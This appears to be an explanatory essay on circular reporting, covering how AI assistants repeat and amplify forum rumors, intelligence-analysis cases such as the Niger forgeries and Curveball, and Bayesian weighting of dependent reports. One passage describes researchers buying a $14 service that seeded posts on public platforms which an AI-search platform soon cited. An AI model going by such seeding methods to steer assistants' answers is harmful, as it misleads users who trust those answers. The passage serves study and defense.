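# Circular reporting between AI assistants and the online communities they read

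## What circular reporting is and how an AI assistant can take part in it

Circular reporting, or false confirmation, occurs when a claim from one source reaches a reader by several routes and the reader mistakes the agreement for independent confirmation. Journalists, historians and intelligence analysts have to guard against it. In a classic case, before the Iraq war, several agencies repeated claims from forged documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger. Wikipedia's version is nicknamed citogenesis, in which a newspaper copies an unsourced statement from a Wikipedia article and an editor then cites the newspaper to support the statement.

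AI assistants have added a new link to such chains. These language models answer questions, often by searching the web and restating what they find on forums, social networks and wikis. People then post the answers on the same sites, where later searches can find them.

A report is any text that states a claim, whether a post, an article or an assistant's answer. A report's origin is the observation or invention it ultimately derives from. A relay is a report that passes on an earlier one without adding any observation, even if the wording is entirely new. The lineage is the record of which report took the claim from which other report.

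### Reliability, plausibility and independence

Judging a claim involves asking whether the source is reliable, whether the claim is plausible given everything else one knows, and whether the reports of it are independent. Reports are independent if their authors gathered their information separately, so that one author's error does not make another's more likely. Reports can be plausible and come from reliable sources without being independent. A careful newspaper that repeats a plausible forum post adds its reputation to the claim, but possibly no new evidence. If its reporter called the manufacturer before publishing, the newspaper has made an observation of its own.

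*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model that treats plausibility, reliability and independence separately. It represents plausibility as a prior probability and reliability as a record of how often each source has been right and wrong. To account for independence, it tracks the set of distinct observations behind each report, including those inherited from earlier reports and any the report adds. It then merges these sets so that each observation counts only once. Two reports and twenty reports therefore yield the same probability if they contain the same observations. The model takes the lineage of each report as given, which is a large assumption on the open web, where posts seldom name their sources.

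A claim can still be true if the reports repeating it turn out to be circular. The repetition adds no evidence, so the claim is only as credible as its original source.

### How a post gets into an answer

A post can reach an answer quickly through retrieval, the step in which an assistant fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. The system seldom searches for the user's question as typed. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. Google, in its guide for website owners, calls its version "query fan-out". For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to separate searches on herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention.

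The search engine returns a ranked list of pages. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which another component may then score the pages again for relevance and credibility. The system copies passages from the remaining pages into the model's context window, the text it works from. The model writes an answer from that text and adds citations. Engineers call the whole procedure retrieval-augmented generation.

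None of these public accounts mentions a step that checks where a page got its claim. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) describes the summaries at the top of the company's search results as designed to show information "backed up by top web results". A summary backed up by five top results would meet that description even if all five took the claim from one post. The guide for website owners lists forum discussions among the material that the AI features can show.

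The citations are a less reliable guide to the answer's sources than they seem. Liu and colleagues note from earlier measurements that retrieval, citation and use are separate stages, so a system may fetch a page and not cite it, or cite a page that had little effect on the text. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a 2024 finding that up to 57% of citations in such systems were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model answered from memory and then attached a page that happened to match.

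Training is the slower route by which a claim can reach an assistant's answer. Developers train models on very large collections of text, mostly from the internet, and a model can repeat a claim from that text without searching. A post written today has no effect by this route until a developer has collected the page, trained a model on it and released the model. No one can tell from the answer where the claim came from, because a model cannot attribute what it learned in training to a particular document, as Druck and Smith (2026) point out in *RAG Collapse*.

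Retrieval takes hours or days. When Liu and colleagues published ordinary posts about a concept they had made up, 8 of 10 AI-search platforms cited the posts within a week, after delays ranging from 24 hours to more than five days. At that speed, an answer can return to the discussion that produced it while people are still arguing. A model can also absorb a rumor in training and then find it again by searching. Its own knowledge and the web will then seem to agree, though both may go back to one post.

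### An invented rumor, step by step

The Veldra 3 is an imaginary bicycle lamp whose maker has published nothing about its battery. That makes the battery a data void, a subject on which little reliable text exists, so a search returns whatever people have posted.

| Day | Where | Text | Taken from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cycling forum | "My Veldra 3 dies after two hours now. Maybe they switched to a cheaper battery this spring?" | The owner's lamp (running time); a guess (battery) |
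| 2 | Reddit | "People are saying Veldra went to a cheaper battery this spring." | The forum post, without a link |
| 3 | X | "Veldra secretly downgraded the battery. Typical." | The Reddit post, without a link |
| 5 | An assistant's answer | "According to users, Veldra switched to a cheaper battery in the spring." | The Reddit and X posts; it cites only the X post |
| 6 | The same cycling forum | "Confirmed: Veldra switched to a cheaper battery in the spring." | The assistant's answer, which the poster does not mention |
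| 12 | Another assistant's answer | "Multiple sources confirm that Veldra moved to a cheaper battery." | All four posts |

The whole chain contains one observation, which is that a single lamp ran for two hours. Nobody has seen a different battery.

On day 2 the Reddit user drops the "maybe", so readers can no longer tell that the claim began as a guess. The user also leaves out the original author and the two-hour lamp, which was the only thing anyone saw. People do this without help from machines. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found inflated claims in around 30% of scientific findings relayed by media outlets. On day 3 the X post drops even "people are saying", so it shows no sign of having a source. It also adds the word "secretly", an accusation that nobody made on day 1.

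On day 5 the assistant rewrites what it has fetched. Belem and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting on sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Five language models paraphrased the sentences, simplified them or rewrote them as news. Another model judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain, and the researchers compared its judgments with those of 129 people. Between 37.5% and 64% of the plain paraphrases of scientific findings changed the level of certainty. When the scientific original was least certain, four of the five models made it sound more certain in 50% to 75% of cases. Larger models did this too, and an explicit instruction to preserve certainty reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. These rates may not apply to forum posts, but a hedged guess is the kind of text the models distorted most.

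Attributions disappear in the same way hedges do. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a 195-word news article through chains of 100 calls to one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling it each time to pass on the important parts. About nine of the 26 details they tracked survived. The city's name survived every chain, but hedges and quotations mostly disappeared within the first few steps. Most rumors go through far fewer than 100 steps, but the Veldra chain is long enough for these early losses.

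The same experiments suggest that an assistant might tone down the angry post on X. Texts that began at very different levels of assertiveness all drifted toward about 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the model toned down overstatements as well as making hedged claims firmer. But human readers rated the text that came out of the chains as more credible and more polished than the original. The tone of "Secretly downgraded the battery. Typical." puts readers on guard, and an assistant that restates the rumor calmly removes that reason for doubt.

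The answer cites the X post, which is a relay. OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. Here, the X post supports the main claim, that the battery is worse, but not the date, which came from the uncited Reddit post. The main claim passes the check even though it began as a guess two steps further back. Many answers would fail even this check. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an EBU study in which journalists from public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news, found serious sourcing problems in a third of them.

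On day 6 a forum user pastes in the answer, shortens it, adds "Confirmed" and leaves out where it came from. A machine-written answer that relayed the guess now looks like a post by a knowledgeable person. It appears directly beneath the original guess, and the lamp's owner may well feel vindicated. By day 12 a search finds the guess, the two repetitions and the supposed confirmation, in four different wordings on three sites, although there has been no new evidence since day 1.

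In real threads, a single post often combines a fresh observation with a repeated claim. For example, a second owner might write on day 4 that their lamp also dies after two hours, "so it must be the new battery". The running time is a fresh observation and deserves weight, but the claim about the battery is a relay. Independence therefore has to be judged separately for each claim, and counting pages or authors is not enough to establish it.

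### Closed loops and one-way laundering

Even if nobody had pasted the answer into the forum, the assistant would have given the rumor a neutral tone, a citation, and whatever trust the reader places in the product. This is one-way laundering. The claim becomes more credible, but no new page is added, so the next search finds the same three posts. In a closed loop, the assistant's output becomes part of the sources from which assistants answer, as happened on day 6.

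Anyone tracing a laundered claim back from an answer will find things that people wrote, but in a closed loop part of the trail leads back to an earlier answer, often without a label. A closed loop can also repeat, and confidence can speed it up. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, every round adds one report from the model and one to three relays from simulated people, none of which contains new evidence. There are more relays when the model is confident and people have come to trust it.

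It is harder to say how often loops close in practice. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found AI-generated pages among the citations of four popular generative search engines on questions about politics, health and the environment. Druck and Smith ran a commercial detector over the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions, most of which asked for comparisons of products, places and the like. The detector classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. But these studies cover AI-generated pages of any origin, and a loop closes only if the page derives from an assistant's answer about the same claim.

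Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite Growth, therefore created the loop artificially. They had a model answer a question ten times from real web pages and expand one of the answers into an online article. They then put the article among the pages and asked again. In one test, all ten answers named the same items for 3% of the comparison questions before any such article was included, and for 22.8% after a single article replaced one of the original pages. When the articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, about three-quarters of questions still ended in uniform answers. The models also cited their own articles more often than expected from the articles' share of the pages.

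These simulations included no new human writing, which the real web would supply. Their questions had no single correct answer, so the experiment measured a loss of variety rather than the spread of a falsehood. The relevant result for the Veldra rumor is the first one, that a single returning page among five to ten was enough to shift the answers.

### Accident and deliberate seeding

Nobody in the Veldra story lied. One person guessed, others were careless, and the software worked as designed. But someone can also create the same kind of chain deliberately. Marketers call it "trading up the chain" when they plant a claim in a minor outlet so that larger ones will pick it up, and an industry called generative engine optimization now sells visibility in AI assistants' answers.

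Liu and colleagues bought such a service once, for $14. Within 28 minutes, the vendor placed 13 posts about a fabricated research topic on five public platforms. Within an hour, one AI-search platform had cited one of the posts, and its answer contained marker phrases that no answer had contained before the purchase. This single purchase shows that an attempt takes little money and time, but it can't establish how often these services work.

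Neither a planted post nor a careless repetition adds a new observation, but an investigator will find different evidence in each case. Tracing an accidental chain back far enough may lead to a first post that said only "maybe", which settles the matter. A planted claim can be stated confidently from the start, and whoever planted it has reason to make the posts look unconnected. The two kinds also mix, because if a planted claim catches on, people who believe it will repeat it honestly.

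Google tells website owners that chasing inauthentic mentions across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its ranking systems favor good content and other systems block spam. Experiments by Liu and colleagues, which covered ten platforms, not just Google, only partly support this. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site went uncited for a week, but articles on sites that the platforms already tended to cite were cited on topics where they had little competition.

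## How intelligence services grade sources, and how one report came to look like several

Intelligence analysts faced the problem of the Veldra rumor long before the web. They often receive the same claim in several reports, from people they will never meet, and have to decide whether the reports are independent. Many services grade such reports with the "Admiralty code", a system that the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed around the Second World War. NATO and the US Army use versions of it.

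The grade has two parts, a letter for the source and a number for the information. The US Army's version has these requirements:

| Source reliability | Requirement | Information credibility | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reliable | No doubts; a history of complete reliability | 1, confirmed | Logical, consistent with other information, and confirmed by independent sources |
| B, usually reliable | Minor doubts; mostly valid information in the past | 2, probably true | Logical and consistent with other information, but unconfirmed |
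| C, fairly reliable | Doubts; some valid information in the past | 3, possibly true | Reasonably logical; agrees with some other information; unconfirmed |
| D, not usually reliable | Significant doubts; some valid information in the past | 4, doubtful | Possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| E, unreliable | A history of invalid information | 5, improbable | Not logical; other information contradicts it |
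| F, unknown | Too little history to judge | 6, cannot be judged | No basis for judging whether it is true |

F and 6 are not the bottom of the scales. They mean that the rater doesn't know.

The letter rates the source's record, and the number rates a single report. Raters are supposed to assign them separately because a source with a perfect record can be misinformed (A5), and a known liar can report something that other people have also seen (E1). A single blended grade would put both cases somewhere in the middle, and the reader would not know whether to check the source or the report more closely.

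The two scales match two of the three questions in the previous section, reliability and plausibility. Independence has no scale of its own. It is only a condition for a grade of 1, and it is the only difference between a 1 and a 2. A rater who mistakes a relay for a second source will therefore raise the grade to 1. The same mistake can also affect the lower grades, because a 3 requires agreement with some other information and a relay always agrees with its source.

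A rater following the Veldra rumor might start with F6, because nobody knows the forum user and there is no other information on the subject. The Reddit post agrees with the forum post, so the claim becomes an F3. After the X post, the claim fits everything available and becomes an F2. The post that begins "Confirmed" makes it an F1. The letter has correctly stayed at F throughout, but the number has gone from "cannot be judged" to "confirmed" even though the only evidence is still one lamp.

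The wording of the top grade varies. A NATO standard from 2003 reserved it for information that "originates from another source than the already existing information". Read strictly, this excludes a report that only relays the existing information. But a rater in a hurry may see a different name on the second report and consider the condition met, and neither version of the code includes a procedure for checking where a report originated.

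### How raters use the scales

Raters have trouble keeping the two grades apart. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review experiments on the code from the 1960s onward. In 1968, Baker and colleagues found that raters mostly gave matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3. In 1978, Miron and colleagues found signs that raters use the source's reliability as a cue to the information's credibility, but not the reverse. If a careful newspaper repeats a rumor, raters may therefore give the rumor a good credibility number because of the newspaper's reliability letter, before anyone has looked for confirmation.

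Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence methods, criticized the criteria in 2019 as imprecise. The criteria give no hit rate for "usually reliable", for instance. They suggested that B2 is reportedly popular because it lets raters present information as valuable without sounding overconfident, which makes the grade comfortable to defend. If most reports carry the same grade, however, the grade is of little use to the reader.

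People also read the codes inconsistently. In a 1975 experiment by Samet, US Army captains saw the grade of a report on each of two camps and chose which camp was more likely to come under attack. They separately assigned a probability to every grade. In a third of cases, these probabilities did not support their choice.

Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, and 175 members of the public, to judge information from its grades alone. A better grade on either part raised ratings of accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and likely use. When the parts conflicted, the analysts thought an E1 more likely to be accurate than an A5 but called the A5 more trustworthy, although the question was about the information and not the source. In both groups, a better number made more difference when the letter was also good. If that holds in practice, an undeserved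 1 does the most damage on a report from a respected source, whose repetitions people are also least likely to question.

Mandel and colleagues' 2023 finding that people give less stable ratings to mixed grades such as A5 than to matched ones such as A1 now looks doubtful. Kelly and colleagues asked analysts for ratings twice, scored the differences by another rule, and found that ratings of the matched grades were the least stable. The earlier effect may have come from how the researchers measured it.

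The participants in this study saw only the grades, not the reports behind them, so the results show how people use a grade of 1 but not how often raters give one to a relay. The best evidence on that comes from official inquiries into particular failures.

### What US analysts have to disclose

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, uses written descriptions of sources instead of grades. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. They must also state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong.

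Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts add an endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source, and should cite the "most original source" that has the information in usable form. They also describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its access to the facts, its motives, the age of the information and the possibility of deception. If they cite something that may change or disappear, such as an internet post, their agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

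Independence comes up only in the "source summary statement", where the analyst assesses all of a product's sources together and should say which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. An analyst could therefore cite five reports and describe each one accurately without telling readers that all five came from one person. The rule about the most original source would help only if the analyst can reach that source, and a foreign service may refuse to reveal it.

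In December 2024 ODNI issued a more specific standard for public and commercial data, which also covers AI-generated material, Federal News Network reported. According to a guide by Pangea Research, a citation must make clear when a data provider is not the original source. It should then name who created the data, where it is hosted, and what the provider changed. Under the same guide, analysts must also document AI tools as sources, with details such as the model's version and the prompt. Those details help a reader judge the tool, but they do not show where it got a particular claim. When an assistant restates a forum post, the rule about providers is more useful, because the assistant is repackaging what somebody else wrote.

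The first versions of both directives date from 2007. Two years earlier, a presidential commission had reported on what the agencies got wrong about Iraq's weapons. Two cases in its report show what such disclosure was meant to prevent.

### The Niger uranium documents

The forged documents mentioned in the previous section described a sale by Niger to Iraq of 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore. Italy's military intelligence service passed their contents to the CIA in three reports in late 2001 and early 2002. One report included what the Italians called the "verbatim text" of the agreement. Because the CIA did not have the documents themselves, it could not inspect a letterhead or signature.

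Several governments and offices then repeated the claim. On September 24, 2002, the British government said in a public paper that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. In October the US agencies wrote in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was trying to buy uranium, and that a foreign service had reported a planned shipment from Niger. A few days later an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the deal. In January 2003 President Bush repeated the claim to Congress as something "the British government has learned". An American official later said that the same bad information had been arriving by different routes.

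The main argument that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program concerned some aluminum tubes, and experts at the US Department of Energy rejected it. The department still endorsed the conclusion, partly because of the reports about uranium. Readers of the estimate saw that the department accepted the conclusion despite rejecting the argument about the tubes, which looks like a second line of evidence.

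Secrecy hid much of the dependence, because services share conclusions more readily than sources. The CIA complained that the British had not shared their supporting information. The rest was hidden by office routine. CIA officers who received the embassy's documents kept no copies and did not forward them to headquarters, because the papers had already gone to the State Department through its own channels. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned in October that the documents were probably fake, but the CIA's weapons analysts obtained copies only months later. When senior officials asked about uranium in January, the answers they got were based on the original reports and did not mention the warning.

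Comparing the embassy's documents with the "verbatim text" in the CIA's files should have shown that the two had a common origin. Reading the documents would also have discredited them. Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw at once that they were forgeries. The letterhead was wrong, the agreement cited an outdated law, and one document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The IAEA's director told the UN Security Council on March 7, 2003 that the documents were forged, and the CIA concurred four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*. By then the United States had had the documents for five months. The presidential commission called them "transparently forged" in its *List of Findings and Recommendations*.

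Some of the evidence was independent of the forgeries. In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no contract with Iraq, but recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. His account counted against a sale but modestly supported the weaker claim that Iraq had been interested in buying uranium. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the trip had made the original reports of a deal more credible to most analysts. They seem to have counted evidence of Iraq's interest as evidence of a deal.

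The inquiries still disagree about the weaker claim, that Iraq sought uranium. Britain's Butler inquiry found in 2004 that the government had credible intelligence "from several different sources" that Iraqi officials sought uranium from Niger in 1999, as the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* reported. The inquiry argued that the forgery did not undermine the British assessment, because Britain did not have the documents when it was made. The CIA's experience weakens this argument, because the agency did not have the documents either when it received the three Italian reports, which depended on them entirely. Settling the matter would require knowing where the British sources got their information, which the inquiry did not publish. CIA analysts wrote in June 2003 that without the forged material they no longer had enough reporting to conclude that Iraq had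 pursued uranium abroad. The Senate committee considered the suspicion reasonable on the information available at the time, but found that the estimate had overstated it.

### Curveball

Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons factories in Iraq. All the reports came from one Iraqi, codenamed Curveball. The National Security Archive notes that CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who had arrived at a German refugee center in 1999.

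German intelligence officers interviewed him, refused the Americans direct access, and passed on summaries. The Pentagon's service thought its job was only to relay the reports, so it did nothing to check him and assumed that analysts would judge the contents. The analysts could judge only whether his story was technically possible and fitted what they already believed. Each office that passed the story on made it seem more authoritative without adding any new observations.

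Three other sources each provided one report that seemed to confirm the factories. One of them, introduced by an Iraqi exile group, was already a known fabricator. The Pentagon's intelligence service had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, and analysts were using the report again by July. Another source took back his account in October 2003. The published version of the commission's report omits most details about the third. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies attributed their judgment to "multiple sensitive sources".

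This was only partly circular reporting. Curveball's 100 reports had one origin and should have counted as one source. The other three sources may well have invented or misremembered their stories without any contact with him, and a search for copying would not have exposed them. Separate reports can all be wrong, especially when the sources know what their listeners expect to hear, which is why the code also grades reliability.

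The estimate also described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The commission concluded that the word was apparently meant to convey only that his story was technically plausible, while an ordinary reader would take it to mean that the man himself was reliable. The word thus blurred the two ratings that the Admiralty system keeps separate. A separate letter for his reliability would have been awkward to assign, because an honest rater could hardly have given him anything but an F when no American had been able to vet him.

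At a CIA meeting in December 2002, staff disagreed about whether Curveball's reports had been confirmed. An officer from the division that dealt with the Germans argued that the supporting evidence proved only that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The officer added that Curveball could have learned some of what he knew from published material. A weapons analyst replied that the reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source had confirmed them. The analyst seems to have won. A memo written the next day added that several allied services had judged the core of the reporting reliable in 2001. But those services were assessing the same man's statements, so their agreement only added more opinions about one source.

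Before the war, satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's mobile factories supposedly used. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. After the invasion, investigators interviewed Curveball's former supervisors and learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret program began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the factories. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports in May.

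Analysts could have counted sources instead of reports without any access to Curveball. In the autumn of 2002, the chief of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans heard that Curveball might be a fabricator. He thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. The commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* calls part of the problem "layering". Analysts built broad assessments on narrower ones and left out the narrower ones' uncertainties, much as the Reddit user in the Veldra story dropped the "maybe".

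The commission could not establish why the doubts did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN on February 5, 2003. The division chief recalled warning both the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and its director, George Tenet. McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and Tenet denied discussing Curveball with the division chief.

### The Steele reports and the Yahoo News article

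In October 2016 the FBI asked the US court that approves national-security surveillance for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The application relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. Steele was working for the research firm Fusion GPS on a project that the Clinton campaign and the Democratic Party funded through a law firm. The FBI also cited a Yahoo News article of September 23, which described similar allegations about Page's meetings in Moscow and attributed them to a "well-placed Western intelligence source". That source was Steele, who had briefed reporters that month.

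Most of Steele's material came from one contact, who had gathered it from acquaintances. When FBI agents interviewed this contact in January 2017, he described parts of it as hearsay and casual talk, and his account differed from Steele's in important ways. Steele had passed information to both the FBI and Yahoo News, so the two accounts that appeared in the application came from the same chain of sources.

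In a footnote to its application, the FBI told the court that the article generally matched Steele's research and that his client or the law firm had probably given the information to the press. A careful reader could therefore see the common origin, although the case is usually summarized as the FBI mistaking the article for independent confirmation. The FBI's error was to add that it did not believe Steele had spoken to the press directly. It based this on his statement that he had shared his research only with the FBI and his client. The Justice Department's Inspector General, who reviewed the applications in 2019, found that the FBI's own file contradicted that statement, because Steele had also told agents that he gave information to the State Department.

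This mistake had more to do with the source's reliability grade than with the article's independence. A source who briefs reporters while investigators are still looking into his claims, and who gives an incomplete account of his contacts, deserves a lower grade. FBI agents met Steele in early October, after the article appeared and before the application went to court, and could have asked him whether he had talked to Yahoo News. The FBI stopped using him as a source in November after he spoke to another magazine, but it repeated the assurance about the Yahoo article in its later applications. Steele acknowledged the briefings in a London court case in 2017.

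The article's purpose in the application is still disputed. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee argued in 2018 that the FBI had used it to corroborate Steele. The committee's Democrats replied that the FBI cited it to inform the court of Page's public denials. The footnote supports the Democrats' account, since it would be odd to offer an article as confirmation while explaining that it probably came from the same research. Even so, a judge reading quickly would have seen the allegations twice, once under a news organization's name. The Inspector General found no corroboration for the specific allegations about Page in Steele's reports.

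### The wrong year on Wikipedia

The same thing happens with trivial facts, and it is easier to trace when every step is public. In 2009 somebody added the wrong release year, 1991, to the Wikipedia article on the Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch that came out in 1989. In 2011 the BBC gave the year as 1991 in an article about the watch, and Wikipedia's editors could then cite a respected publication for it.

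The error was hard to remove. People contacted primary sources more than once, and the sources confirmed 1989 each time. But Wikipedia's rules generally favor published secondary sources over editors' own inquiries, and the BBC is normally a reliable secondary source. Editors restored the correct year only in 2019, after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, described the case as an example of citogenesis and gave them a source to cite.

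The BBC article gave no source for the year. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article with its date, so anyone could have seen that 1991 was there two years before the BBC printed it. These dates show that the BBC article could not have been the basis for the original edit, and they are a good reason to ask the BBC's writer about the source. They don't prove copying, since both could have drawn on an older text. In this case people had gone further and asked those in a position to know. The rule gave more weight to the reputation of a relay than to the answer from the origin. In the Admiralty code, this amounts to letting the letter, which grades the source's reliability, decide the number, which grades the information's credibility.

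### Which of these checks an assistant can use

An assistant can most easily take over the checks that need only text. It can work out whether July 7, 2000, was a Wednesday, check whether a law was in force on a given date, and put dated pages in order. In the Veldra story, it could notice that the post beginning "Confirmed" is newer than the other three and contains no measurement, photograph or statement from the maker, all without knowing who wrote it.

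ODNI's rule about citing the most original source also applies here. Under that rule, the assistant would have cited the cyclist's forum post on day 5 instead of the post on X, if it could find the forum post without a link. A source summary statement could be a single sentence in the answer, such as "One owner reports a shorter running time and guesses at the cause, and the other posts appear to repeat the guess." That is shorter and more informative than a list of four citations. It would also separate the reported running time from the guess about the battery, a distinction that analysts failed to make with the former prime minister's testimony about Niger.

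Physical evidence can help an assistant as much as it could have helped the analysts who saw the wall. Photographs of the battery's label from before and after the spring would be stronger evidence than any number of posts. But such evidence may not exist online, and in a data void it usually doesn't. The assistant then has to report that the claim cannot be judged, which is what a rating of 6 means.

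The letter grades work poorly for forum posts and assistants' answers. They depend on a record of past reports from a source the service can recognize, and most people who post in a forum thread have no such record, so nearly all of them would get an F. Grading the site instead of the person doesn't solve this, because battery engineers and people who are joking post on the same forum. An assistant's answer shouldn't be graded on the product's general accuracy either. If the answer restates a post, it should get the same letter as the person who wrote the post.

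An assistant usually cannot question the source. In the Steele case one direct question might have corrected the application, and Curveball's story collapsed once CIA officers could show him the satellite images. An assistant that answers within seconds has no time for an interview. A slower research agent could email Veldra or post a question in the thread, but it would have trouble establishing who was replying or what that person had seen. Posting the question would also add another page that mentions a cheaper battery. The user is often better placed to write to the maker, and an assistant can at least suggest it.

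The codename also helped intelligence officers. Once someone counted the reports that carried it, they could see that nearly 100 came from one man. Forum users have no such label. One person can post under four names on three sites, and different people can independently choose the same words, so an assistant has to work out which posts come from the same person before it can count its sources.

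## How much weight repeated reports deserve

Once an assistant has worked out who wrote which post, it still has to decide how far each post should change its opinion. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, because out of 20 such claims one would be true and 19 false. Each new report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

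new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is a 5% chance, before anyone posts anything, that Veldra has switched to a cheaper battery. An owner then reports that their lamp dies after two hours. Lamps also fail early for other reasons, but suppose such a report is four times as likely if the battery has changed as if it hasn't. The report raises the odds of a switch from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%, so the rumor is more credible but still probably false.

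If four more owners independently find the same thing, each report multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the probability rises to 46%, 77%, 93% and finally 98%. Together the five reports are nearly conclusive, though none is strong evidence on its own.

Now suppose the other four posts only repeat the first. The people who posted them never looked at a lamp, so once the first post exists, the repetitions are equally likely whether or not the battery has changed. Their likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 17%. Double counting, or treating each repetition as a new observation, would raise it to 98%.

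The wording of the posts may not reveal whether one is a copy or they are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule that uses only what reports say can be right in both cases. With two identical reports about the battery, the right answer is 17% if one is a copy and 46% if they are independent, so a single answer for both cases will be off by at least 14 percentage points in one of them. Knowing exactly how reliable each author is doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that knowledge.

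Similar wording is still a useful clue, but Bara built a test in which it misled. A program estimated how many separate sources were behind each set of four reports by grouping reports with similar explanations. Changing only the wording changed the average number of groups by about 1.4, while raising the actual number of sources from one to four changed it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no change. Bara wrote the explanations to make the wording conflict with the actual number of sources, so the test can't show how often this happens in real threads.

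### Reports that are partly dependent

Reports can depend on each other even if nobody copied anything. Suppose all five owners timed their own lamps during the same unusually cold spring. Cold weather makes batteries run down faster, so if it explains one owner's short running time, it probably explains the others' too. Their five reports together are stronger evidence than one report but weaker than five independent ones.

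Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how much less. They considered sources that each estimate some quantity with an error, and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For k equally accurate sources, with a correlation of c between the errors of any two, that number is:

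effective number of reports = k / [1 + (k − 1)c]

All k reports count in full when their errors are unrelated (c = 0), and they count as one report when their errors are identical (c = 1).

The formula comes from the precision of an average. If each estimate's error has variance v, the average of k independent estimates has error variance v/k. If the errors are correlated, this variance rises to v[1 + (k − 1)c]/k. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would be equally precise.

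For the five lamps, let c be 0.5. The effective number is then 5/3, or about 1.67. The odds grow by a factor of 4 to the power of 1.67, which is about 10, rather than by 4 five times over. They become 10 to 19, a probability of about 35%.

Adding more lamps would hardly help. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by k turns it into 1/[c + (1 − c)/k]. As k grows, (1 − c)/k shrinks toward zero while c stays the same, so the effective number can never exceed 1/c. With c at 0.5, a thousand owners count for less than two independent ones, and the rumor stays below 46%. Averaging over many lamps cancels out the faults of individual lamps, but not the effect of the cold, because it affected all of them.

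| Correlation c | Effective number of 5 reports | Probability after 5 reports | Limit on the effective number | Probability at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98% | none | approaches 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 71% | 5 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 35% | 2 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 22% | 1.25 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 17% | 1 | 17% |

Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low". In the second row, even a correlation of 0.2 makes an unlimited number of reports worth only five independent ones.

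The formula is exact for estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variances and correlations. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, showed that the same factor can be used as an exponent on the odds, as above, if the experts' own log-odds are normally distributed. Forum posts that only say yes or no don't meet that condition, so for them the formula is only a guide.

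The size of the formula's error depends on the case. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact weights for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. When three reports from one source agree and the correlation is 0.3, they are worth 1.70 independent reports, compared with 1.88 under the formula. At a correlation of 0.6, the figures are 1.27 and 1.36. The gap is wider for the lamp rumor. If each report is right 80% of the time (a ratio of 4 to 1) and c is 0.5, the same model puts the rumor at about 25% instead of 35%, though both figures are far below 98%.

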